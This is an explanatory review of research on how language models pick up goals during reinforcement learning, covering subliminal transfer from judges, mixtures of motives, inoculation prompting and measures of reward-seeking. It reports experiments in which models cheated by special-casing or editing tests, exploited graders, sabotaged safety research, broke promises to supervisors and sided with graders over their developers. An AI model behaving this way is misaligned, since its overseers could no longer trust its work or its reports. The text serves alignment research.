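Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's trait could still reach a student that learned only from scores of its own writing. They used two small chat models as students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each step of training worked as follows:

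1. The student wrote eight lists for each of 32 prompts. Depending on the experiment, the lists contained invented words or numbers such as 4.27. The rules rejected any list that named one of the animals under study.
2. The judge scored each list by the log-probability that it would have written the list itself. It was a copy of the student's starting model with a preference for one animal, which came either from a prompt ("You love elephants...") or from fine-tuning on 400 examples.
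3. The system converted each score into an advantage by subtracting the average for the group of eight and dividing by the standard deviation.
4. The student's weights changed to make lists with positive advantages more probable, subject to the usual KL penalty.

Training lasted 80 steps. Because any training can shift a model's opinion of elephants by chance, Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting weights and prompts but a judge with a different favourite, such as tigers. They measured each student's preference on 40 questions with the margin

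B = average of [log π(elephant) − log π(tiger)],

and defined transfer, S, as half the difference between the two runs' changes in B. If B rises by 0.05 with the elephant judge and falls by 0.02 with the tiger judge, S is 0.035.

Kim and Choi dropped two of the 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals because the starting model wrote too few valid lists. They established transfer statistically in 18 of the other 46, always in the judge's direction, and six of those 18 used only numbers. In one of the 18, the student's early lists included words such as "squishy" and "slithery", which hint at a slug. Leaving that case out did not change the conclusion about the other 17.

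The effects were small. S averaged 0.035 in the established cases and never exceeded 0.082. If a student began with no preference between two animals and had to name one, an S of 0.035 would mean it named the first 50.9% of the time with one judge and 49.1% with the other. Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in twelve cases. In two of them, the student chose the judge's animal detectably more often, but by less than one percentage point, and neither result remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

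To test whether the judges' different tastes caused the transfer, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list in two of the cases. They trained the students on the average of the two scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. Transfer fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one case and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, although the students moved about as far from their starting point as before.

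### What one update does

Kim and Choi explain the transfer with an approximation for a single step. The change in the student's preference is roughly

ΔB ≈ η × Σ A(c) k(c),

where the sum runs over the lists c, η is the learning rate, and A(c) is a list's advantage. The factor k(c) measures how much making that list more probable also raises the preference margin. It depends only on the student. To compare two judges, one replaces A with half the difference between their advantages, d(c).

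The same scores can have opposite effects on two students. Suppose the first judge gives two lists advantages of 1.0 and −1.0, and the second gives them 0.8 and −0.8. The judges agree about which list is better, but d is 0.1 for the first list and −0.1 for the second. If a student's k is 2 for the first list and −1 for the second, the sum is 0.3 and the student moves towards the first judge's animal. For a student with those values of k swapped, the sum is −0.3 and it moves away.

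For this kind of transfer, a judge's preference must affect its scores, and those scores must favour lists that move the particular student in the right direction. Kim and Choi found that the preference affected the scores in 45 of the 46 cases. With invented words, judges gave higher scores to strings containing letters from their animal's name. With numbers, naming an animal in the prompt made the judge give higher scores to larger or smaller numbers, regardless of the animal's real size.

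The second condition varied more. In 35 cases with eight versions of each judge to average over, the alignment between d and k before training correlated at 0.49 with the eventual transfer. This initial alignment did not predict the outcome of individual runs, because the alignment changed as the student changed.

### Judges built on other models

Kim and Choi then changed only the judge's model, switching it to the other family so that Qwen scored Llama and Llama scored Qwen. None of the 46 cases met their standard for transfer, and the precision-weighted average S fell from 0.016 to 0.002. Across the same cases and random seeds, transfer was 0.010 higher when the judge was the student's own model (95% interval 0.006 to 0.014). A more cautious calculation that weighted every case equally put the difference at 0.011, but its interval just included zero.

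A larger judge from the student's own family did no better. Kim and Choi retrained the students from eight cases where transfer had already been established, using 8-billion-parameter judges. The average S was 0.041 with the student's own model as judge, −0.007 with the larger model from the same family, and 0.012 with the larger model from the other family. Choosing cases that had already succeeded probably inflates the 0.041, but none of the 16 new combinations met the standard.

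The larger and unrelated judges' preferences did affect their scores, but these judges favoured different lists. On the same lists, the score difference between two such judges correlated at most 0.12 with the score difference between the student's own two judges. Each judge tended to favour lists that its own network associated with the animal, and those associations varied from model to model.

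This is the best direct evidence that something can pass from judge to student through scores because they share a starting model. Sharing a family was not enough in the cases tested. The evidence also suggests that a common origin should matter less when every model can recognise the cue, as with the letters of an animal's name. Among the Qwen students that wrote invented words, those whose gradients were better aligned with the Llama judge's preferences showed more transfer, with a correlation of 0.84 across ten cases. There was no clear relation with numbers, where the models had no common cue. Most qualities that developers want to reward, such as accuracy or politeness, are more like the letters, since unrelated models can recognise them in an answer.

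Students had to share a starting model with their judge to pick up its incidental preference for an animal, but not to learn its main criterion, which was how typical a list was. Typicality accounted for most of each score, and its part was 10 to 100 times as large as the part due to the animal. Students trained by unrelated judges also learned to write valid lists, and they usually moved about as far from their starting point as students trained by related judges, or further.

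### How far this resembles ordinary training

Kim and Choi use an unusual reward, although they describe their method as the most common form of reinforcement learning on language models. Most judges give a rating or a verdict, but theirs gave the exact log-probability of the student's text. Every token affects that number, so it can reflect slight associations that a rating would be too coarse to capture. A judge asked to rate lists of random numbers on a scale of 1 to 10 would probably give many of them the same score.

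Kim and Choi partly answered this objection by replacing each group's eight scores with fixed values that preserved only the order. Transfer hardly changed in the two cases they tried, although the ranks in a whole run contain at most about 39,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes. Precise scores are therefore unnecessary, but the judge must still rank eight nearly meaningless lists consistently. Kim and Choi did not test coarse ratings, pass-or-fail verdicts or a reward model trained on human comparisons. Such a reward model might well have suitable incidental preferences, because reward models inherit value biases from their base models.

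### Whether the transmitted trait is a goal

Kim and Choi measured the probabilities of words and found that the student was slightly more likely to name elephants. This meets part of the standard for the strongest grade of inheritance, because the questions about animals were unlike the lists in training. But it does not show that the student pursues anything, or that the trait guides a choice between competing outcomes, because the experiment never required the student to act for the sake of an animal.

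It is also doubtful that the student acquired the judge's preference at all. When Kim and Choi changed the judge's prompt from "You love" an animal to "You hate" it, the judge's preferences about number size stayed largely the same. They trained students in six cases with each wording. They established transfer towards the animal in five cases with "love", in three with "hate", and in two when the prompt said only that the judge had read about the animal. So in some cases mentioning the animal was enough for transfer, whatever the judge's attitude towards it.

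They also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and differed only in which one was preferred. These judges applied the preference correctly to new comparisons. But in three cases where the original judges produced an average S of about 0.023, the new ones produced −0.017. So a judge can have a preference without passing it on to the student, even when both start from the same weights.

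Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits closer to safety concerns, using judges whose prompts said they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive. Each was paired with a judge said to love being polite, gentle or neutral. Six of the twelve cases had established transfer at the end of training, but in two of these the student had moved away from the judge's trait. The strongest effect was a shift towards harshness in Qwen. The tests asked the Qwen and Llama students to describe their own manner, and the choices implied by their answers shifted by at most one percentage point. Kim and Choi did not test whether the students treated users more harshly.

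Subliminal learning from text has produced stronger effects. *Subliminal Steering* cites studies in which students acquired statistically significant misalignment from their teachers. Those students imitated their teachers' text, which gave them far more information than a score would have.

### Reward models from a different checkpoint

*RewardBench 2* reports experiments with 17 reward models that used ordinary scores. The chat model Tulu improved much less when its reward models had started from Meta's chat model than when they had started from Tulu. The table gives the range of results in each group. Accuracy is the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their values can be compared only within a column.

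| Reward models | Accuracy | Best of 16 answers from the untrained policy | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from Tulu, with suitable data | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from Tulu, with data from other kinds of prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Meta's chat model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three from Tulu, deliberately poor | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

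Tulu scored 54.1 before this training, so the reward models from Meta's chat model added at most 2.3 points, while the first group added at least 5.4. Differences in how the reward models were trained do not explain the gap. With the same comparisons, learning rate and number of passes, policies trained with reward models from Tulu scored 59.5 and 60.3, and one trained with a reward model from Meta's model scored 56.4. With a larger set of comparisons, the scores were 60.4 with a reward model from Tulu, and 54.5 and 55.8 with reward models from Meta's model. The gap also remained when the researchers weakened the KL penalty.

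Tulu and Meta's chat model share a pretrained ancestor, so common pretraining was not enough for a reward model to train the policy well. The reward model also didn't need to start from the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the successful reward models started from a later version of Tulu that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and the policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9. Something about Tulu's training after pretraining seems to have mattered, although three mismatched reward models and a single policy are a small sample.

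Another possible explanation is that the mismatched reward models were less accurate on Tulu's answers. The best-of-16 results are evidence against their being less accurate from the start, since the reward models from Meta's chat model were better at choosing among the starting policy's own answers. But they may have become less accurate as training changed the policy's answers. Best-of-16 only selects among answers the starting policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can push the policy towards answers on which a reward model makes mistakes.

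The spread of the scores may matter too. *RewardBench 2* cites evidence that a reward model's usefulness in training depends on how much its scores vary across the policy's answers, as well as on its accuracy. Suppose two answers are equally likely before training and β is 0.05, the value used in these experiments. If one reward model scores the better answer 0.05 higher, the ideal policy gives that answer 73% of the probability. If another scores it 0.5 higher, the ideal policy gives it more than 99.9%. A best-of-16 test would select the same answer with either reward model, but the trained policies would be very different.

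Another explanation follows from the formula for a single update if B stands for the policy's skill instead of its liking for an animal. Training then improves the policy only if reinforcing the high-scoring answers makes it more skilful in general. A reward model from another checkpoint might reliably pick the best answer and still favour answers that do little to improve this policy when reinforced. Measuring the reward models' accuracy and the spread of their scores throughout training would help to separate these explanations, but the published results do not include those measurements.

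## Which of several equally rewarded goals the policy adopts

If two goals earn the same score in every training episode, the reward model's scores cannot make the policy prefer one of them. Which goal the policy adopts then depends largely on how strongly its backbone represents each one and on what the policy already tended to do when reinforcement learning began. Developers can also influence the outcome through the wording and order of training, without changing any rewards.

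### A coin and a wall

The earlier toy model of a game agent can be extended to a test in which the coin moves. In that model, the log-odds of moving right are a weighted sum of two inputs, "coin" and "wall". Each input is positive when the object lies to the agent's right and negative when it lies to the left. The backbone represents the coin with strength 1 and the right-hand wall with strength 2. Both lie to the right in every training level, so the inputs are 1 and 2 during training.

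As before, weights that start at zero grow in proportion to their inputs. The inputs here are in the ratio 1:2, so their contributions to the log-odds (weight times input) are in the ratio 1:4. When the log-odds reach 5, the agent moves right 99.3% of the time, and the coin contributes only 1 of the 5.

In a test level, the coin is on the left and the wall is still on the right. The coin now contributes −1 and the wall 4, for a total of 3, so the agent goes to the wall with probability 0.95. This happens even if the reward model rewards only the coin and scored every training episode correctly. If the coin instead has strength 2 and the wall strength 1, the total is −4 + 1 = −3, and the agent goes to the coin with probability 0.95. In this model, sharing a backbone with the reward model therefore helps only to the extent that the coin is the stronger feature.

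The agent's starting weights also affect which goal it adopts. Suppose they are 2 for the coin and −1 for the wall, with the original strengths. In training levels the contributions cancel, so the agent at first moves left or right equally often. In the test level they add up to −4, and it goes to the coin 98% of the time. Training until the total in training levels reaches 5 adds 1 to the first weight and 2 to the second, making them 3 and 1. The test total is then −3 + 2 = −1, so the agent still prefers the coin, but less strongly, going to it 73% of the time.

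A few levels that separate the goals can have a large effect. A level's pull on the log-odds is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of earning the reward. For the agent that started from zero, the pull is about 0.007 in an ordinary level, which it has almost mastered, and 0.045 in a level with the coin on the left, or about seven times as strong. This may help explain why Langosco and colleagues' agent went for the coin much more often after they moved the coin in just 2% of training levels.

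### How an early lead grows

The coin and the wall influenced every decision together. A policy might instead act on one motive in some episodes and another in the rest. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, describe such a policy as a mixture,

π(y | x) = w₁ π₁(y | x) + w₂ π₂(y | x) + … ,

where each πᵢ is a fixed way of behaving and its share wᵢ is the probability that the policy behaves that way. Training changes only the shares. Each share is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), where ηᵢ is an adjustable number, and gradient ascent on the average reward changes ηᵢ at the rate

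wᵢ × (rᵢ − R),

where rᵢ is the average reward of that way of behaving and R is the average for the whole policy.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in this process, ways of behaving that earn less than the maximum reward eventually disappear. They also prove that among those that tie for the maximum, any that starts out more common than another increases its lead. Both have the same advantage, rᵢ − R, but the policy reinforces the more common one more because it samples it more often.

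For example, suppose one motive has a share of 15% and another has 5%. Both always earn a reward of 1, and the policy fails and earns nothing the other 80% of the time. Solving the equations gives these shares as training proceeds.

| First motive | Second motive | Failure | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 80% | 3 |
| 41% | 9% | 50% | 5 |
| 96% | 3% | 1.3% | 34 |

The second motive gains at first, because it is better than failing, and then declines as the first grows. The proof uses the reciprocals, exp(−ηᵢ), which fall at the same speed for any two motives with equal rewards, so the difference between them stays the same. Here the reciprocals start at 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 and 1/0.05 = 20. By the last row they have fallen to about 0.4 and 13.7, which makes the second reciprocal 34 times the first.

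This amplification depends on the learning rule. Under natural gradient ascent, the ratio of the two shares stays at three to one, and they end at about 74% and 25%. If both motives produce the same answers in training, a KL penalty does not counteract a shift from one to the other, because the penalty compares probabilities of answers and the shift leaves those unchanged. The ideal policy described earlier preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers, but this does not fix the ratio between motives that produce the same answers.

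The research group Geodesic used the same mathematics to model a policy with three patterns of thought. One usually fails. The other two, which Geodesic calls aligned and misaligned, succeed equally often in training, but the misaligned pattern behaves differently elsewhere. Geodesic varied the starting shares of these two patterns while keeping the initial success rate low. The runs looked identical during training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned pattern generalised well.

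Chance can also affect which goal the policy adopts, because real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. When Geodesic started two equally rewarded actions at the same probability, different runs ended up favoring different actions. Results varied more between runs with small batches and large steps. Two policies trained from the same checkpoint with the same reward model could therefore acquire different goals, which is a reason to repeat any experiment on inheritance with several random seeds.

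An early lead can even temporarily outweigh a difference in reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks and cheating always works. If the policy starts with 19% honest attempts, 1% cheating and 80% failure, the first update raises η for honesty about 14 times as much as for cheating, so the policy learns to be honest first. But once failures are rare, cheating has the higher advantage, and with enough training the policy switches to cheating.

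Geodesic says these models do not prove that language models behave the same way. These models assume that motives are separate and fixed, and that rewards are exactly equal. Geodesic suggests that a motive to only pretend to be honest may lead to mistakes during training and earn slightly less reward, in which case an honest motive could win from a smaller starting share.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also built language models that behaved like such mixtures. They labelled prompts containing multiple-choice science questions "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", using the same questions under both labels, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on 1,500 answers by two invented characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, while Bob did the reverse. Every answer began with the character's name, so the researchers could tell which character the model was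 using. After fine-tuning, it used each about half the time.

They then applied reinforcement learning to 480 prompts, all labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, while accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero. Training under label B instead led the model to answer as Bob and reduced accuracy under label A to zero. With Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose from 46% to 92% under the trained label and fell from 44% to zero under the other.

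The result did not require artificial labels or named characters. In one variation, the prompts were science questions and reading-comprehension questions, with no labels. Training on reading comprehension reduced accuracy on science from 36.5% to zero. In another, the two characters had no names but reasoned in different languages. The character that reasoned in Chinese answered only under label B. Training under label B raised the use of Chinese under label A from 40% to 95%, although the reward did not depend on language. Accuracy under label A fell from 55% to 11%. This variation included a KL penalty, which did not prevent the change.

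The researchers deliberately created this failure. The original Gemma could answer under both labels, but they fine-tuned it on characters that each refused under one. A character who answered everything would have earned as much reward as Alice in training, but no such character was available to select. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select among existing ways of behaving, and that the selected behavior can extend to situations that were never rewarded, but it does not show how often ordinary pretraining produces characters like these.

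Alice and Bob did not earn equal rewards either, since Bob refused every question under label A. A third experiment, whose prompts included years, comes closer to a tie. The researchers mixed three characters in proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. The first answered questions up to 2024, the second up to 2025 and the third up to 2026, and each refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 rewarded the second and third characters equally, and the second reached 81%. Its share could not have passed 75% if the ratio between the two had stayed at three to one. This is consistent with some amplification, but the evidence is weak because the fine-tuned model matched the intended proportions only roughly. Further training on questions from 2026 raised the third character to 96%, while accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero throughout.

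### The same outcomes for different reasons

A grader that scores only final answers can reinforce reasoning it would have rejected. In 2025, researchers tested this by training GPT-4o-mini on programming tasks in which one of the supplied tests was wrong. The model could pass that test only by cheating, with code that made an exception for the faulty case. With a system prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means, it cheated 28% of the time.

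The researchers kept only examples whose final answers were honest, checked many of them by hand, and ended up with 146 for training. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these examples with the original system prompt and another copy without it. On new tasks of the same kind, the first copy cheated less than before training, but the second cheated significantly more.

The model's written reasoning may explain this. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. Without the system prompt, nothing in the task called for attention to the tests, so training taught the model to reason that way unprompted. On new tasks, the same reasoning sometimes led it to cheat. This fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, whether or not the designers had them in mind.

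Training other OpenAI models on the same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with. But every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it. The effect therefore does not depend entirely on a shared starting model, whereas subliminal learning usually does. The experiment used fine-tuning on selected answers rather than reinforcement learning. It also did not include training on the code without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the reasoning was responsible.

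### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

If prompts can make a model learn to cheat from honest examples, they might also keep it from learning bad habits from bad examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025) tested a method that adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt and leaves it out when people use the model. If the model already produces the behaviour because the prompt requests it, training should be less likely to make that behaviour the default.

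One of their experiments closely resembles confounded training. Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In training, every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0, 1 or 2. The test reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. In the best case, telling the model during training to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambiance recovered most of the lost accuracy. Instructions that named an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, worked much worse.

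The coin-and-wall model shows roughly why this could work. Suppose the training prompt also tells the agent to go right, and the backbone represents this instruction with strength 4. The coin, wall and instruction then contribute in the ratio 1:4:16. When their contributions total 5, the wall contributes only 0.95 and the coin 0.24. If the instruction is then removed and the coin is on the left, the agent goes to the wall 67% of the time, compared with 95% before. If the agent had obeyed the instruction from the start, it would have learned even less about the wall. Similarly, Wichers and colleagues found that the requests that best produced the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave the most protection against it.

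But the instruction has only weakened what this agent learned about the wall, and the agent still has not learned to pursue the coin. In the restaurant experiment, the model could already recognise a favourable review, so it had a better concept to rely on. Inoculation should therefore work best when the policy already has the intended concept and tends to use it.

Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) recounts how MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in 2025 on programming tasks whose graders the models could fool. The models learned to exploit the graders and also became more broadly misaligned; for instance, they sabotaged safety research. When a system prompt presented such exploits as acceptable during training, the models still learned them but did not become broadly misaligned.

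Jose and Stastny reproduced this with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. One of their prompts included the words "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat, while models trained without them scored higher.

They then tried to give the model the same attitude in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate, and judged its own cheating more favourably. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and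 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them.

Documents could influence later training when they did not contradict an association the model already had. Another set linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. A model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons much more often after it learned to reward hack, but learning to reward hack had no such effect without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with misconduct, and that the earlier documents were too few to break that link.

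The model's stated opinion was that cheating is compatible with good conduct, yet learning to cheat still increased its misconduct. Its opinion therefore did not show which of its associations reinforcement learning would strengthen. This matters for inheritance because a reward model's judgements come from the same kind of training as that opinion. The experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and larger or better-designed collections of documents might prevent the increase in misconduct.

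The evidence for inoculation is also mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with open models. Their models reliably learned to cheat but became broadly misaligned only in some runs and on some tests. They trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompts, and the highest rates of misconduct on their two most sensitive tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. With only one run per prompt, chance could account for the difference.

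The wording of an inoculation prompt may matter a great deal. Jose reports in *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* that in one case the only prompt that eventually worked borrowed heavily from the prompt used to create the training data. Developers who do not know exactly what they want to prevent would struggle to write such a prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it, so a model might pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when certain cues appear in the context.

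Some models never acquire the broad misconduct that inoculation is meant to prevent. In 2026, researchers used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied programming tasks with exploitable graders, without telling the models about the exploits beforehand. Both models learned to cheat and did so in some unfamiliar settings, but training did not increase their misconduct on Anthropic's six tests, where scores stayed close to zero. The models did not become broadly misaligned even when the researchers told them during training that cheating was evil and then rewarded them for it.

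The same two models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. The researchers think that reinforcement learning taught them a collection of tricks instead of a new character. In the earlier experiments, models received information about the exploits in advance, through prompts or documents, which may have encouraged broader changes. But the studies also used different models, tasks and training methods, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

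### Goals learned in sequence

Earlier training can also determine which goal a policy adopts later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small networks from scratch to find coloured shapes in mazes, with 12 possible goals such as a red cross or a blue diamond. The main comparison included 108 agents, some of which learned one goal and others two in succession. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

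Reaching a red cross earns the same reward whether the agent pursues red objects or crosses. An agent trained on red crosses mainly preferred crosses, while an agent trained on red diamonds mainly preferred red objects. Across all goals, shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three-quarters of an agent's choices, predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

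Brown and Young explain these preferences with much the same arithmetic as applies to the coin and the wall. Their model assigns each feature a strength, and each stage of training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed target. If features do not affect one another, each feature's share of the increase is proportional to the square of its strength. The fitted squared strengths were about 8.9 for the cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond, which is why red ranks below shape for a red cross but above it for a red diamond.

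Goals learned in the first stage of training often persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, training on red crosses increased an agent's preference for crosses much less if the agent had already learned to find red diamonds than if red crosses were its first goal.

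The coin-and-wall agent illustrates both effects. Suppose it first trains in levels with a coin but no wall until the coin contributes 5, then in the usual levels with both on the right. The total is already 5 when the wall appears, so the agent learns nothing about the wall, and it goes to a moved coin more than 99% of the time. If the stages come in the opposite order, the wall gains a contribution of 4 in the first stage and keeps it in the second, while the coin's contribution rises to 5. The agent then goes to the moved coin only 73% of the time.

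In Brown and Young's experiments, order mattered less than this example suggests. A version of their model that left out the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full version, while one that used only the last stage did much worse. The choices therefore depended more on what an agent had learned to pursue at any stage than on when it had learned it. Each agent was trained only once, and none had the knowledge of a pretrained language model.

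If pretrained policies behave similarly, developers could first train a policy to pursue the intended goal in situations where that goal and its rivals lead to clearly different behaviour, before training it where the goals coincide. The first stage would have to change what the policy pursues, since Jose and Stastny changed what their model said about cheating without getting the later generalisation they wanted. The method would also work with any accurate reward model, whether or not it shared the policy's backbone.

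## Whether the policy takes the grader itself as its goal

Developers can rule out many proxies by adding training examples that separate them from the intended goal, as when they move the coin away from the wall. They cannot rule out the goal of satisfying the grader this way, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards and acts accordingly will earn the reward on any added example.

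A policy that takes the grader as its goal has learned a concept of the grader, rather than inheriting the concept of the goal that the grader uses. Suppose a reward model scores answers to medical questions by their accuracy. One policy pursues accuracy, while another gives whatever answer it expects the reward model to score highest. As long as the reward model judges accuracy correctly, both policies give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

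A policy that pursues accuracy and one that pursues high scores behave differently when the reward model is wrong. If the reward model gives a high score to a popular myth, the first policy still gives the correct answer, while the second repeats the myth. They can also behave differently when there is no grader, as may happen after release. The first policy can still pursue accuracy, but the second has no score to pursue, so it might carry on as if a grader were present or do something its developers never saw in training.

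The grader's mistakes also affect which policy training favours. Suppose one policy pursues accuracy, another pursues high scores, and both can answer 100 questions correctly. For each question, the reward model gives 1 to a single answer and 0 to any other, but for five questions it gives the 1 to a wrong answer. The first policy then scores 95 and the second scores 100. With a perfect reward model they would tie, and something else, such as an early lead, would decide which one training favours.

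### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, developed a way to measure how far a model follows its grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it has a concept of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Graders here include the tests and monitors a model meets after training. As Turner argued, a policy can earn high reward without representing reward, so high reward alone does not make a model a reward-seeker.

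Reward-seeking is sometimes obvious. The researchers asked a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, in a prompt that also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4. But capable models can recognise such prompts as tests, so a reward-seeker can pass them. In one case, a model sided with the user because it expected the real grader to reward that.

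To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed through fine-tuning instead of through the prompt:

1. They chose a feature of Python code with two interchangeable forms, such as building a list with a one-line "comprehension" or with a loop.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including news articles and company memos, set in a world where OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. An equal number described another authority that prefers loops. This was OpenAI's leadership, the users of language models or, as a control, a fictional EU law.
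3. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets of documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority wanted but not how AI models behaved, so there was no behaviour to imitate.
4. Both copies wrote code, and the researchers counted how often each used comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D the opposing authority and f the feature, then

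grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − rate of f (G prefers the opposite, D prefers f).

If the copies use comprehensions in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

Rates close to 0 or 100% have little room to move, so the researchers often replace each rate p with its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 points, but in log-odds it is as large as a rise from 23% to 77%.

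The experiment includes an opposing authority because a model may assume that different authorities agree. In early experiments with one authority at a time, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and used comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might assume that they like whatever a grader rewards.

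### The grader's influence during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over three coding-style features and 14 tests, tended to increase over the run against all three opposing authorities. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more willing to obey any authority it had read about.

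The rise was clear on short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere. On coding tasks that involved ethical dilemmas, the grader's lead over users probably shrank. Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, which could have inflated the rise. The rise persisted when the researchers counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, but on ten of the tests, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met that criterion.

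They then replaced coding style with honesty. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, which it then needs to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Grader gap |
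|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about 87% of the time. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep the promise, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. In another test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one. However, the documents described situations similar to the promise test, which may have made their contents easier to recall during that test.

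Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained on programming tasks with exploitable unit tests (small programs that check whether code works). Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the trained version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged from watching the training that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster than Kimi K2.5.

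The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned. In the earlier experiments, where the same two base models learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned, the researchers thought the models had learned a collection of tricks. The larger gap suggests that gpt-oss-120b, at least, can also learn a more general tendency to do what graders reward without adopting a malicious persona.

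### What the grader gap leaves open

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. On three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training it to please users moved it towards them on all four tests.

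The method therefore seems better at detecting a change in a model than at showing which authority influences it most. For example, if the documents about graders are more believable than those about users, any single measurement will be biased toward the grader. That bias would not easily explain why the gap between grader and user grows from one checkpoint to the next when both checkpoints learn from the same documents.

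The gap also does not show why a model sides with the grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as preventing training from changing its goals. Both motives produce the same behaviour while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode, and argues that some similar motives are at least about as plausible.

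A model might also follow a grader out of something closer to obedience. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the grader often reasoned that a grader had higher priority because it came from OpenAI. Obedience explains less well why the late o3 checkpoint sides with the grader against OpenAI's own leadership.

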